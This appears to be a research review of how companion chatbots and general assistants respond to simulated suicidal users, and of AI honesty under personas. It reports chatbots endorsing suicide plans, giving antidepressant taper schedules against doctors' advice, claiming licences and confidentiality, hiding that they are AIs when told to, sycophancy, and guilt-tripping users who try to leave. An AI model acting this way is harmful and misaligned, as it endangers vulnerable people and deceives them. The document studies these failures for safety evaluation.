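Conversations with the companion apps contained an average of 15.1 instances, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as Replika, so product type does not fully account for the results.

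Claude averaged 1.4 instances per conversation, but they were clustered. At least one appeared in 46.7% of its conversations and five or more in 10.0%, whereas a random spread would have given about 75% and about 1%. Claude therefore handled most conversations cleanly and a few quite badly. Some of the clustering arises because a single reply can count several times and some of the simulated people were harder to help than others.

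The gap in referrals was larger still. When the simulated person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, only 5.4% of the companion conversations contained any referral to a crisis service or other professional help, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. When the person was explicitly planning suicide, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%, so about four in five companion conversations contained no referral in any of the companion's 20 replies.

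The best assistants asked about self-harm much earlier. When the 13-year-old began one conversation by writing that everyone would be better off without her, Claude and GPT-5.5 both asked in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself.

### When the user has a plan

The Character.AI personas fully recognised the danger in 61.7 to 88.3% of conversations involving suicidal thoughts, but in 16.7 to 28.3% of those involving suicide planning, even though an explicit plan should be easier to recognise than a vague remark.

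Part of this fall probably comes from the scoring. A conversation counted as fully recognised only if the chatbot's replies matched the seriousness of the danger in at least 60% of the turns that showed any danger, and the chatbot didn't miss any statement about a plan or an attempt. Such statements were far more common at the planning stage. Recognition also fell for Grok, from 100% to 70.0%, and for Claude, from 100% to 76.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini stayed above 96%.

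The count of harmful behaviours, which the scoring rule does not affect, also rose. Replika's average went from 6.0 to 18.0 instances per conversation and the Best Friend's from 10.6 to 21.2, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may be more sensitive to explicit talk of suicide. That could explain some of the rise, but the same judge counted fewer harmful behaviours in GPT-5.5 and Gemini as the danger became more explicit.

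The kind of harm also changed when the user had a suicide plan. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations about planning (71%), the chatbot portrayed suicide as peaceful or normal, helped the plan along, or gave information the user could act on. These behaviours were much rarer when the user had no plan. Replies that shamed the user became less common, mainly because the Bully Cheerleader produced fewer of them.

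Kind characters were not always safer. When Wei and colleagues tested character platforms with harmful questions, characters cast as friends were safer than average. But in MIRROR-Eval, once the user had a plan, the Best Friend produced slightly more harmful behaviour than the Bully Cheerleader (21.2 instances against 19.7). An agreeable friend is more likely than a bully to support a plan, though the bully may be cruel about it.

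Results also depended on who was asking for support. The widow fared worst. When she had a plan, the companions averaged 29.2 harmful instances per conversation, compared with 7.7 for the general assistants. The 26-year-old woman was an exception, for no obvious reason, in that the companions averaged fewer harmful instances when she had a plan (8.9) than when she did not (14.2). Each companion average is based on 40 conversations.

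### How far to trust the scores

MIRROR-Eval used simulated people rather than real people in crisis. A simulated person may disclose a plan more readily than a real one, or keep talking when a real person would close the app. Liao and colleagues set every character in Singapore, and some of them mixed in Singlish, the local colloquial English. A model trained mainly on American conversation may have missed hints that it would catch in another setting. Missed hints can't easily explain the missing referrals when someone had stated a plan outright.

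The larger weakness is that the study relies on a single AI judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the rubric and largely agreed with its definitions, but they didn't check whether the judge applied them correctly to the transcripts. Some of its decisions look doubtful. In one reply, Grok told the 13-year-old "Those feelings are real and they matter" and gave her two crisis lines. The judge marked this as validating harmful beliefs, although the rubric says acknowledging a feeling doesn't count.

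The count also gives every harmful behaviour the same weight. Most of GPT-5.5's marks with users who had no plan were for substituting itself for human company, and it was never marked for giving methods or instructions. A conversation with five marks for substituting itself for human company would appear in the table, while one with a single mark for giving instructions would not, even though the instructions are more alarming.

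Of the nine harmful behaviours, the experts agreed least on how to define substituting for professional care. Only four of the six accepted the definition before the researchers revised the rubric. This behaviour also rose most in companion conversations about planning, but excluding it changes the comparison little. At the planning stage, the companions had about 3.5 times as many harmful instances as the general assistants with this behaviour included, and 3.4 times as many without it.

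An earlier study with human judges had similar results. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion platforms and 10 general assistants. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

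| Paediatricians' rating | Companions | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |
| Fully empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% |

Only a third of these conversations were about suicide, but the ratings were similar across the three situations. The empathy result is the most surprising, since warmth is supposed to be companions' strength. Liao and colleagues also found the companions less empathetic. When the user had suicidal thoughts, the companions listened without judgment about 60% as often as the general assistants did.

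Mental-health apps have had less testing of this kind. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a pilot study of eight chatbots acting as therapists and two companion chatbots. All ten reacted immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But when a depressed girl said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", three supported the idea, including both companions. Across six harmful proposals, the therapist chatbots endorsed an average of 25% and the companions 58%. With only two companions, that gap could easily be due to chance. The missed euphemism is consistent with a broader finding by Zuromski and colleagues that chatbots of all kinds do worse when people hint at suicide or reveal it gradually, as teenagers often do.

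### Replika's habit of agreeing

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, looked more closely at what a companion does instead of asking or referring. They built nine simulated people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic outlook of an incel. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and the researchers gave the simulated people standard questionnaires to check that their answers matched those descriptions. Each then talked to Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode.

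The conversations began with 40 exchanges of small talk to give Replika some history with the user. The simulated user then worked through nine risky situations, such as planning to drink every night or giving Replika their bank details. This produced 1,674 pairs of messages, which GPT-5 labelled by type and as harmful or harmless. Its harm labels matched the researchers' on 86.8% of the 250 pairs they checked.

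Replika supported the user or mirrored what they said in 90.9% of its replies. It changed direction in 3.3% and set a limit in 1.4%. Of all replies, 15.2% were harmful, but more than a fifth of the exchanges were opening small talk, so the rate in risky situations was probably higher.

The same supportive manner was safe or harmful depending on what the user had just said. After a user said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful. When a traumatised user described drinking to get through the night, Replika promised to help her continue. In one situation where a depressed user wanted to withdraw from other people, 46.9% of the replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

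Replika did much better when the depressed users talked about suicide. Juneja and Lomidze found harm in 6.2% of replies to a user who wondered whether anyone would miss them, and in none of the replies to one who thought others would be better off without them. These results seem hard to reconcile with MIRROR-Eval, where 76.7% of Replika conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours.

Several differences between the studies help to explain the gap. Juneja and Lomidze's suicidal users had no explicit plan, whereas Replika did worst in MIRROR-Eval with users who were planning suicide. Juneja and Lomidze called a reply harmful if it encouraged or normalised the danger. Liao and colleagues also counted replies that played the danger down, which was Replika's most common fault with users who had no plan. Each of Juneja and Lomidze's percentages is also based on only about 32 replies.

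A harmless reply in Juneja and Lomidze's sense may still be poor crisis handling. Of the 372 replies that Replika gave to the two depressed users, none received the label for setting limits and starting a crisis protocol. Each reply could have only one label, so a supportive reply that also mentioned a helpline might not be counted there. Still, Replika seems to have avoided making things worse mainly by being sympathetic, without going on to set limits or start a crisis protocol.

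The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI with two popular romantic characters, deliberately avoiding those advertised as toxic, and found that 35.7% of replies were harmful. Supportive replies were again a common source of harm, and 60.3% of those that followed a risky intention were harmful.

### How a kind reply can do harm

A reply to someone in distress usually responds to the person's feelings and also takes some position on what they believe or intend. The danger lies mostly in that position, so a reply can respond very warmly to the person's feelings and still be harmful.

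Suppose the user who writes late at night gets this reply: "Of course you feel invisible. People never see how special you are. I do, and I'm all you need." The first sentence is sympathetic, but the second reinforces the belief that nobody else cares, and the third gives the user a reason not to contact anyone. An equally warm reply could ask about suicide directly: "That sounds so lonely. I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about suicide?"

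The transcripts contain many harmful replies. When the simulated widow told Replika that she was about to end her life, it answered as though wishing her a peaceful night and said it would be there whenever she wanted to talk. In another conversation, Character.AI's Best Friend retold her preparations in the style of a novel and praised them as loving and practical. Neither reply contains an insult or a threat, so a check for hostile language alone would pass both.

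The novel-like style may also be dangerous because a character that narrates a scene has to interpret the user's words within the story, and it can make a user's real plan part of the plot. In one conversation with the Best Friend, Character.AI's content filter intervened near the end, but the character resumed describing the user's plan in its next reply.

Recognising the danger does not prevent harmful behaviour. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85.0% of its conversations, yet 82.5% contained five or more harmful behaviours. Across the four general assistants, recognition and harm were only weakly correlated (−0.165). A hostile manner can cause harm as well as a warm one. When a man first mentioned suicidal thoughts, Character.AI's Therapist responded with contempt, mocking his drinking and telling him that his family was disappointed in him. The judge rated the risk as fully recognised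 in that conversation because the character had named it elsewhere.

Juneja and Lomidze trace the problem partly to a narrow range of emotion. An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies as curious and 20.7% as caring, while disapproval and disappointment hardly appeared. The researchers suggest that companions should also express concern, hesitation and gentle disagreement. Good friends express all three, so a developer could add them without making the character sound like a customer-service agent.

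Neither study can say whether the fault lies in the model, the persona prompt or the rest of the product.

### What happens to real users

According to Zuromski and colleagues, no study has followed young people over time to find out whether chatbots change their risk of suicide. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it gives no rate for companion apps, and nobody checked the conversations.

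In their role-play study, Deng and colleagues also tracked how the 102 participants felt during a week with the app and the following week without it. Participants reported their mood three times a day while using the app and filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two.

Mood generally rose during a day's conversations. Over the first week, depression scores fell among the 23 people who had begun with high levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety, and among 10 people with milder distress. The study had no comparison group, and people who start with unusually high scores often improve anyway, so the companion may not have caused the improvement.

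In the week without the app, scores in the mildly distressed group rose again. Deng and colleagues call this a rebound and report it as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test statistic they give, Z = 1.05, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.29. The group also had only ten people, so a rebound is possible and worth testing but has not been established.

In 16 interviews, people who used companions described both good and bad effects. One had learned over several months to organise their thoughts and calm down. Another felt comforted during a chat, then felt bad on realising they would rather talk to the character than to people. This preference matters for crisis handling because a person who has drifted away from friends has fewer people to turn to when a chatbot suggests talking to someone.

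Participants' moods improved after talking with mentor or supportive friend characters in every group. Among the most distressed participants, moods were slightly worse after talking with romantic partner characters, although this result was not statistically significant. People chose their own characters, so those who picked a romantic partner may have differed from the rest in other ways.

An automatic filter, whose results the researchers checked, flagged self-harm in only 70 of 17,305 exchanges, or about 0.4%. The characters generally continued the role-play. In one exchange, a participant from the most distressed group asked Walter White, the drug dealer from the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death.

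That answer is faithful to the fiction, and the participant's reported mood did not change. But the system could not reliably tell whether the question was only about the story. Other characters in the study stayed in character while refusing explicit sexual requests with a joke or a firm line, so a character can also pause to ask how the user is without breaking character.

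## What happens to honesty

A companion app can handle a crisis well and still mislead the user about what it is, what it is qualified to do, whether the user is right, or what it feels. A persona prompt alone can stop many post-trained models from disclosing that they are AIs. Training a model to be warmer makes it more likely to get facts wrong and to agree with mistaken users.

### Four kinds of honesty

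Honesty in a companion covers several behaviours, which developers teach in different ways:

- disclosure, or admitting to being an AI when somebody asks;
- honesty about credentials, which rules out claiming a licence, a degree or years of practice;
- honesty about unwelcome facts, or telling users true things they may not want to hear, which is the opposite of sycophancy;
- honesty about the relationship, which rules out inventing a shared past or feelings to keep the user talking.

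Developers teach models to disclose that they are AI largely by example, using supervised fine-tuning conversations in which the assistant identifies itself as an AI. The same examples should also discourage false claims to credentials such as a medical degree, because they show the assistant attributing its knowledge to training.

Some developers have written explicit rules about whether a model may claim to have feelings. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) cite a 2022 set that bars a model from claiming to have preferences, feelings or opinions, and they write that post-training generally follows this principle.

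Telling users unwelcome facts is the hardest kind of honesty to train, because reward training is based on what people prefer and people often prefer agreement. Ishikawa and colleagues review one study that traced sycophancy partly to raters who favoured answers matching the user's beliefs, and another in which alignment training made sycophancy worse over long conversations. A fully post-trained model may therefore be sycophantic because of its maker's training.

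Playing a character works against honesty. A human character has a body and a childhood, so answering "Are you real?" honestly breaks character. A therapist character needs a training history, which the model has to invent. A devoted partner character is supposed to take the user's side in arguments and be sad when the user leaves.

### How a model learns to call itself an AI

Base models rarely describe themselves as AIs. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gave small open models the same prompts, mostly about consciousness and inner life, at many points in their training. One was a Pythia model with 410 million weights, whose pretraining text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Of the 42,500 passages it wrote, 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and a manual check showed that all 62 were accidents. The model usually answered as a person would, such as someone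 discussing meditation.

The base version of Olmo 2 had seen chatbot transcripts during pretraining, and it referred to AIs in 29% of its passages. It seldom wrote as one. When it did, the prompt was usually a story about a chatbot, which accounted for 74% of the cases. Šekrst expresses the difference as a ratio:

ρ = (passages in which the model calls itself an AI) / (passages that mention an AI in the third person)

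The ratio rose from 0.058 in the finished base model to 1.95 in the fully post-trained version. The model mostly described what chatbots do before post-training and mostly spoke as a chatbot afterwards.

Counts of the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training text show where the change came from. The phrase never occurs in Pythia's pretraining data, and it occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to Olmo 2's pretraining data. In the example conversations used to fine-tune Olmo 2, it occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. A developer who selects different conversations, such as chats between friends, would not pass on the habit.

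The habit also depends on formatting. Chat models normally receive hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst left the markers out, the tuned models lost most of their trained way of describing themselves and behaved much more like the base model. An app that gives a post-trained model a plain transcript to continue, as developers do with base models, might therefore lose disclosure without changing any weights. These models are very small, though, and the study followed only Olmo 2 through post-training. Larger assistants have had much more post-training.

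### What a human role does to the answer

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six much larger post-trained text models by asking them what they are in 20 different ways. Each model answered under ordinary assistant instructions and again under a range of personas, some consisting only of a name, a sex and an age ("You are female called Jane who is 20 years old"). Some persona prompts also told the model never to break character or never to admit to being an AI.

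*RealityTest* (2026), also from the institute, used questions written by people. It recruited 784 participants in 49 countries, described a conversation to them and asked what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether they were talking to a machine. It then put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. The role instructions did not mention disclosure.

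In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner. The questions were less direct, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge. Diep counted any acknowledgement of being an AI as disclosure, even if the model then continued in character.

The table shows how often the models disclosed. The *RealityTest* figures come from a follow-up on the six models that had disclosed most often, three of which are speech models.

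| Study | No role | Role assigned | Told to hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | Almost 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest* | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Diep | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |

The rows are not directly comparable, because asking a model with a surgeon persona where it studied is different from asking whether it is a machine. But disclosure fell in all three studies, and all the models had been through post-training. A persona prompt is the smallest of the five departures from a maker's model, and it removed much of the disclosure that the maker had trained into the model.

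Across the 17 text models in *RealityTest*, the rate of disclosure in a role ranged from 8% to 92%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time and the older GPT-4o 13%, although both come from OpenAI, so a developer can apparently train a model to keep disclosing while it plays a part. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in the text results (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). With some wordings, even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half of the time.

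Models nearly always obeyed a direct order to hide that they were AIs. Claude Opus 4.6 said it was an AI in almost 90% of cases when it had no role, but in under 5% after a one-sentence instruction never to say so. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found the same with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The researchers told the models to keep up a human persona and asked each of them five questions 20 times, including one that called it unethical to deceive people with AI. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI.

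None of these three comparisons included base models or lightly tuned ones. Two earlier results suggest such models would do worse. Šekrst's base models hardly ever called themselves AIs outside a story, and Çalık and Akkus's tuning for a friendly voice specifically taught models to stop admitting they were AIs.

### Invented qualifications

A model that accepts a professional role often makes up a career to match. In one of Diep's conversations, the model playing a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also mentioned uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge, so it sounded modest while giving a false reason to trust it.

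Part of this biography came from the prompt, which described the surgeon as renowned, with 25 years of experience at leading hospitals. The financial adviser was described as having helped hundreds of clients. On the first question, the models disclosed 3.8% of the time as the surgeon and 35.4% as the adviser. The two prompts differed in detail as well as in profession, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Larger models were not reliably more honest.

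In a second experiment, Diep kept the surgeon persona and added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be honest if asked what it really was. Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%, perhaps because this made staying in character the whole task. The models could play a surgeon and still be truthful about themselves, but most needed to be told that the role allowed it. The effect ranged across models from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5.

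### Five therapist characters

Character.AI's therapist characters combine a professional role with an agreeable manner. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of them for *No license required*, a January report for the consumer groups Consumer Federation of America and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They chose the four most used general therapist characters and the most popular psychiatrist, each with more than a million recorded interactions. One researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, using PipSqueak, the platform's default model.

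The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant and the psychiatrist who had prescribed it. The script included trouble waking up, little motivation at work and a fear of no longer feeling much emotion. In each conversation, the researcher raised the idea of stopping the medication.

All the characters whose early replies appear in the report began with some caution. In the 48th message of the longest published exchange, the user first suggested stopping, and the therapist character asked about side effects and whether the user had talked to their doctor. About 15 messages later, the user said they wanted to go back to how things were, and the character praised their honesty. When the user then said they had decided to stop, it admired their bravery. A few messages later, the user asked whether this was a good idea, and the character again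 recommended reducing gradually under a doctor's guidance.

By about the 97th message, the character was no longer cautious in this way. When the user asked how to reduce the dose, it gave a schedule without mentioning a doctor. When the user said their psychiatrist thought the drug was good for them, it answered, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." It soon advised the user to trust their instincts.

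The character's resistance gave way when the user stated a wish or a decision and returned when the user asked an open question, as one would expect from a model that follows the user's lead. The psychiatrist character held out for longer. It warned against sudden changes at the 56th message and was still recommending that the user talk to their own psychiatrist more than 30 messages later. Well over 50 messages after that, it told the user it was proud of them for wanting to stop and offered to plan the reduction itself.

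The main fault was that two of the five characters took over the doctor's role by providing a schedule for stopping antidepressants, and one of them encouraged the user to disregard the real doctor. Supporting the wish to stop was less of a problem, because people do stop safely with medical help. All five characters flattered the user, and one said the user knew their own mind better than "anyone with a clipboard".

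One character also claimed to be licensed. Profiles on the platform made the claim more believable, because one introduced its character as a licensed therapist and the psychiatrist's profile offered diagnoses. Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. A notice at the start of each chat warned that the character was not a real person or a licensed professional, but the notice disappeared once the conversation began. Families suing the company have also complained about false credentials.

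All five characters promised confidentiality when the user asked whether they would share the conversation. Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users write. The characters had no way to keep that promise, and a user who believes it may reveal more than they otherwise would.

The test covered five characters on one platform, with one conversation each, and the tester kept pushing in one direction. It shows what can happen to a persistent user but not how often. Hengesbach and Winters did not run the same script on a general assistant, so the results cannot separate the effect of PipSqueak's training from that of the characters' prompts. They note that OpenAI has acknowledged its own safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

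### Warmth and unwelcome facts

Ordinary chatbots already agree with people too readily. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which models giving advice were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad. After using them, participants were less willing to apologise and more certain that they were right.

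Training a model to be warm makes the problem worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tuned five post-trained models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT in a warmer style, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on the rewritten conversations, going through the data twice.

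In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite replies as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validating the user's feelings and using "we" while preserving every fact. They checked a random sample of the rewrites. The training was therefore supposed to change only the style.

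The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, and the warm versions made more errors on all four. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35% depending on the task. The average increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. In one example from the preprint, a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. A warm Llama model replied that it was glad the user had asked and that many such products can contain hidden meat.

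The researchers then gave some questions an extra sentence expressing an emotion, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief about the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
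| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by about 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. A companion app gets more messages from sad people than most software does, so testing it only with neutral questions would underestimate how often it misleads them. The paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages and presumably reflects particular models and conditions.

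Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was responsible for the errors. They trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold versions were between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than those of the originals. The cold versions were significantly more accurate than the warm ones in 79% of the test conditions. The warm models' shorter replies explained little of this gap. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test.

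The control did not separate a friendly tone from validation of the user's feelings, because the warm replies had both and the cold ones had neither. Validating feelings may lead a model to validate beliefs more readily than a friendly tone leads it to make false statements. If so, a developer could keep the friendly tone with less loss of honesty.

The models still refused harmful requests after warmth training, unlike those in many of the tuning experiments described earlier. This may be because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included refusals by ChatGPT in about a sixth of their training conversations. A developer who checked only for refusals would have missed the warm models' loss of accuracy.

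Prompting models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. When users stated a mistaken belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

All five models date from 2024, and large companies use more elaborate training that might balance warmth and accuracy better. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many companion developers to use simple methods like those in their study, and they suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

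In a newer experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models, including three from the Qwen3 family, to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" as a being with feelings and a will of its own. Each model judged its own answers and was rewarded for strong human-like expression. To separate the effect of this training from general damage to the models, the researchers compared each model with a copy trained on reversed rewards.

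The human-like versions were less truthful than their machine-like counterparts, but they were better at resisting questions designed to bring out sycophancy. The training questions may explain this resistance, since some were about independence and how the model felt when somebody rejected its opinion, and a character with its own opinions has a reason to disagree. Human-likeness and agreeableness are separate traits, so a developer could make a companion human-like without making it agreeable.

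### Invented lives and feelings

Even a fully post-trained model may invent a human life when the task seems to call for one. Šekrst asked the finished Olmo 2 assistant to write a diary entry as itself, and in 24 of 25 attempts it described a person's day, with details such as morning birdsong or a jog through the park. This deceives nobody in a stylistic exercise like a diary entry, but a companion is prone to the same invention whenever a user asks how its day was, and the user could believe the answer.

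An invented past does more harm when it supports advice. In the Consumer Federation test, one therapist character told the unhappy patient "I've been there too" and described being stuck on medication that everyone else said was right. The character used this invented experience as evidence against the patient's doctors.

Statements about feelings are harder to judge than statements about the past. When Šekrst asked the Olmo 2 assistant whether it was conscious, it denied it 23 times out of 25. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. She argues that neither answer is evidence about the model's inner life, because training and phrasing produced both. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious. So when a companion writes "I love you", the claim is not as clearly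 false as "I am licensed".

How a companion uses claims about its feelings is easier to assess than whether those claims are true. They are most useful to the company when a user is about to leave, and in Julian De Freitas's study of farewells, more than a third of the characters' replies were manipulative. A character that makes a user feel guilty for leaving is using a claimed feeling to change what the user does, whether or not the feeling is real.

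A model tuned on novels could easily have learned this behaviour from fictional lovers, who often beg each other to stay. A persona prompt might also specify a clingy character. Rewards for engagement could unintentionally strengthen the behaviour, because such tactics can keep people talking after the goodbye. A system that scores replies by whether the user writes back, as Chai's did, would rate these tactics highly.

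Some of the pretence comes from the platform itself, so training the model to be more honest would not remove it. When people stop chatting, Character.AI emails them notices such as "Therapy bot sent you a message". The preview contains a line from the character, and the user has to return to the site to read the rest.

### Whether to keep reminding users

Companion users chose to talk to an artificial character, and many people argue that they do not need repeated reminders that it is artificial. There is some evidence that they already know. *RealityTest* collected 356 reports, from a British survey and Reddit, of people who had been unsure whether they were talking to an AI. Of these, 277 concerned customer service and only seven concerned companions or therapy chatbots. But far more people deal with customer service than with companions, and someone who had come to believe a character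 was real would not report being unsure.

Gausen and colleagues propose that an AI should always admit that it is an AI when somebody asks, but otherwise be free to stay in its role. Under their rule, a companion can answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because the question is about its role, but it has to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully because that question is about what the system is. Users can then check whenever they want. The researchers reject regular reminders because these would spoil the immersion for users who are enjoying a story.

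The proposal depends on people asking whether they are talking to an AI, and a 13-year-old who half believes in a character may never ask. Even in the experiment behind *RealityTest*, where participants had explicit instructions to find out, only 31% of their messages asked directly. Other messages asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call or did not probe at all.

Gausen and colleagues also argue that disclosure trained into a model is the one safeguard an app developer cannot simply remove. For a closed model, which the developer can only prompt, this is true if the training withstands the prompt, but in their tests it did not. With an open model, the developer can remove the disclosure by fine-tuning.

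A more serious objection to reminders is that they could hurt lonely people. Someone with nobody else to talk to may get comfort from a companion, and a message every few minutes that nobody is there could make them lonelier or discourage them from confiding. The concern is plausible, but the evidence for it here is indirect. The participant who told Deng and colleagues about feeling bad for preferring a character to people felt that way without any reminder. Gausen and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results cannot settle the question either.

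Permanent notices are gentler but easy to ignore. Character.AI tells users in small type under every chat that the character is not a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. Gausen and colleagues cite research showing that people stop noticing such warnings over time. This notice stayed on screen throughout the Consumer Federation's test, while the characters promised confidentiality and two of them planned a change of medication.

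Lawmakers have begun to require companion apps to disclose that their characters are AI, but disclosure only protects people from mistaking a character for a human. Someone who knows that a therapist character is software can still follow its advice, particularly if they think software is more objective than their doctor.

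## How much of the gap comes from the model

Companion apps handle crises worse than most general assistants. This is only partly because their models have had less post-training or have lost some of it. Tests of models outside any app show very large differences between them, but several of the models that did badly had full post-training, and in one well-documented case the post-training itself caused the fault.

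### What a finished app combines

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, divides a chatbot into three layers. The model layer is what training has put into the weights. The product layer is everything the user sees and interacts with, such as how the app presents a helpline. The policy layer is the rules that moderators and automatic checks apply. A companion app usually differs from ChatGPT in all three.

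A companion app may also differ from ChatGPT in its memory, which can make support more personal but can also carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. A company that wants long conversations can pursue them through training, the persona prompt or notifications. The app's users may also be lonelier on average than people who want help with a spreadsheet, so more tragedies could occur among them even if the app ran on the same model as ChatGPT.

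Let H(m, p) be the share of conversations that go wrong with model m and persona prompt p, leaving everything else aside. If A stands for the app and G for the general assistant, the gap between them splits into two parts:

H(m_A, p_A) − H(m_G, p_G) = [H(m_A, p_G) − H(m_G, p_G)] + [H(m_A, p_A) − H(m_A, p_G)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of then changing the prompt. Testing the two finished products measures only the left-hand side. Measuring each bracket would require a third test, with the app's model running on the assistant's prompt, which outsiders can seldom arrange.

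Even with that third test, the model's share might not be a single number. In an invented example, 10% of conversations go wrong with the assistant's model and a neutral prompt, 15% with the same model and a persona prompt, 30% with the app's model and a neutral prompt, and 60% with the app's model and the persona prompt. The gap between the first and last setups is 50 points. The model accounts for 20 of those points if it is changed first, and 45 if the prompt is changed first. The persona prompt adds 5 points with the assistant's model but 30 with the app's, so much of the harm comes from the combination.

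MIRROR-Eval has the closest thing to a partial comparison. It tested three very different Character.AI personas on one model, and they scored within eight percentage points of each other. This suggests that the persona mattered less than what the three shared, but they shared the platform's filters as well as its model.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT and Gemini run on fully post-trained models. The allegations in the lawsuits over them are so far unproven, and most of the details below come from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

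In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into months of philosophical conversation that persuaded him life was only suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. The lawyers expect the suits to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding in which one San Francisco court handles many similar claims.

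Other lawsuits make similar claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported in June 2026 that a mother had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

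The Gemini case involves a 13-year-old girl who, according to her lawyers, did not seek out a chatbot. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) states that she began using Google's AI Mode on a school laptop in December 2025, after it appeared in her search results, and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. The suit alleges that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Daily Pioneer's *Google faces lawsuits from parents of 13-year-old* reports that her parents filed the suit in California Superior Court on 4 November 2026, and Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that it was removed to federal court.

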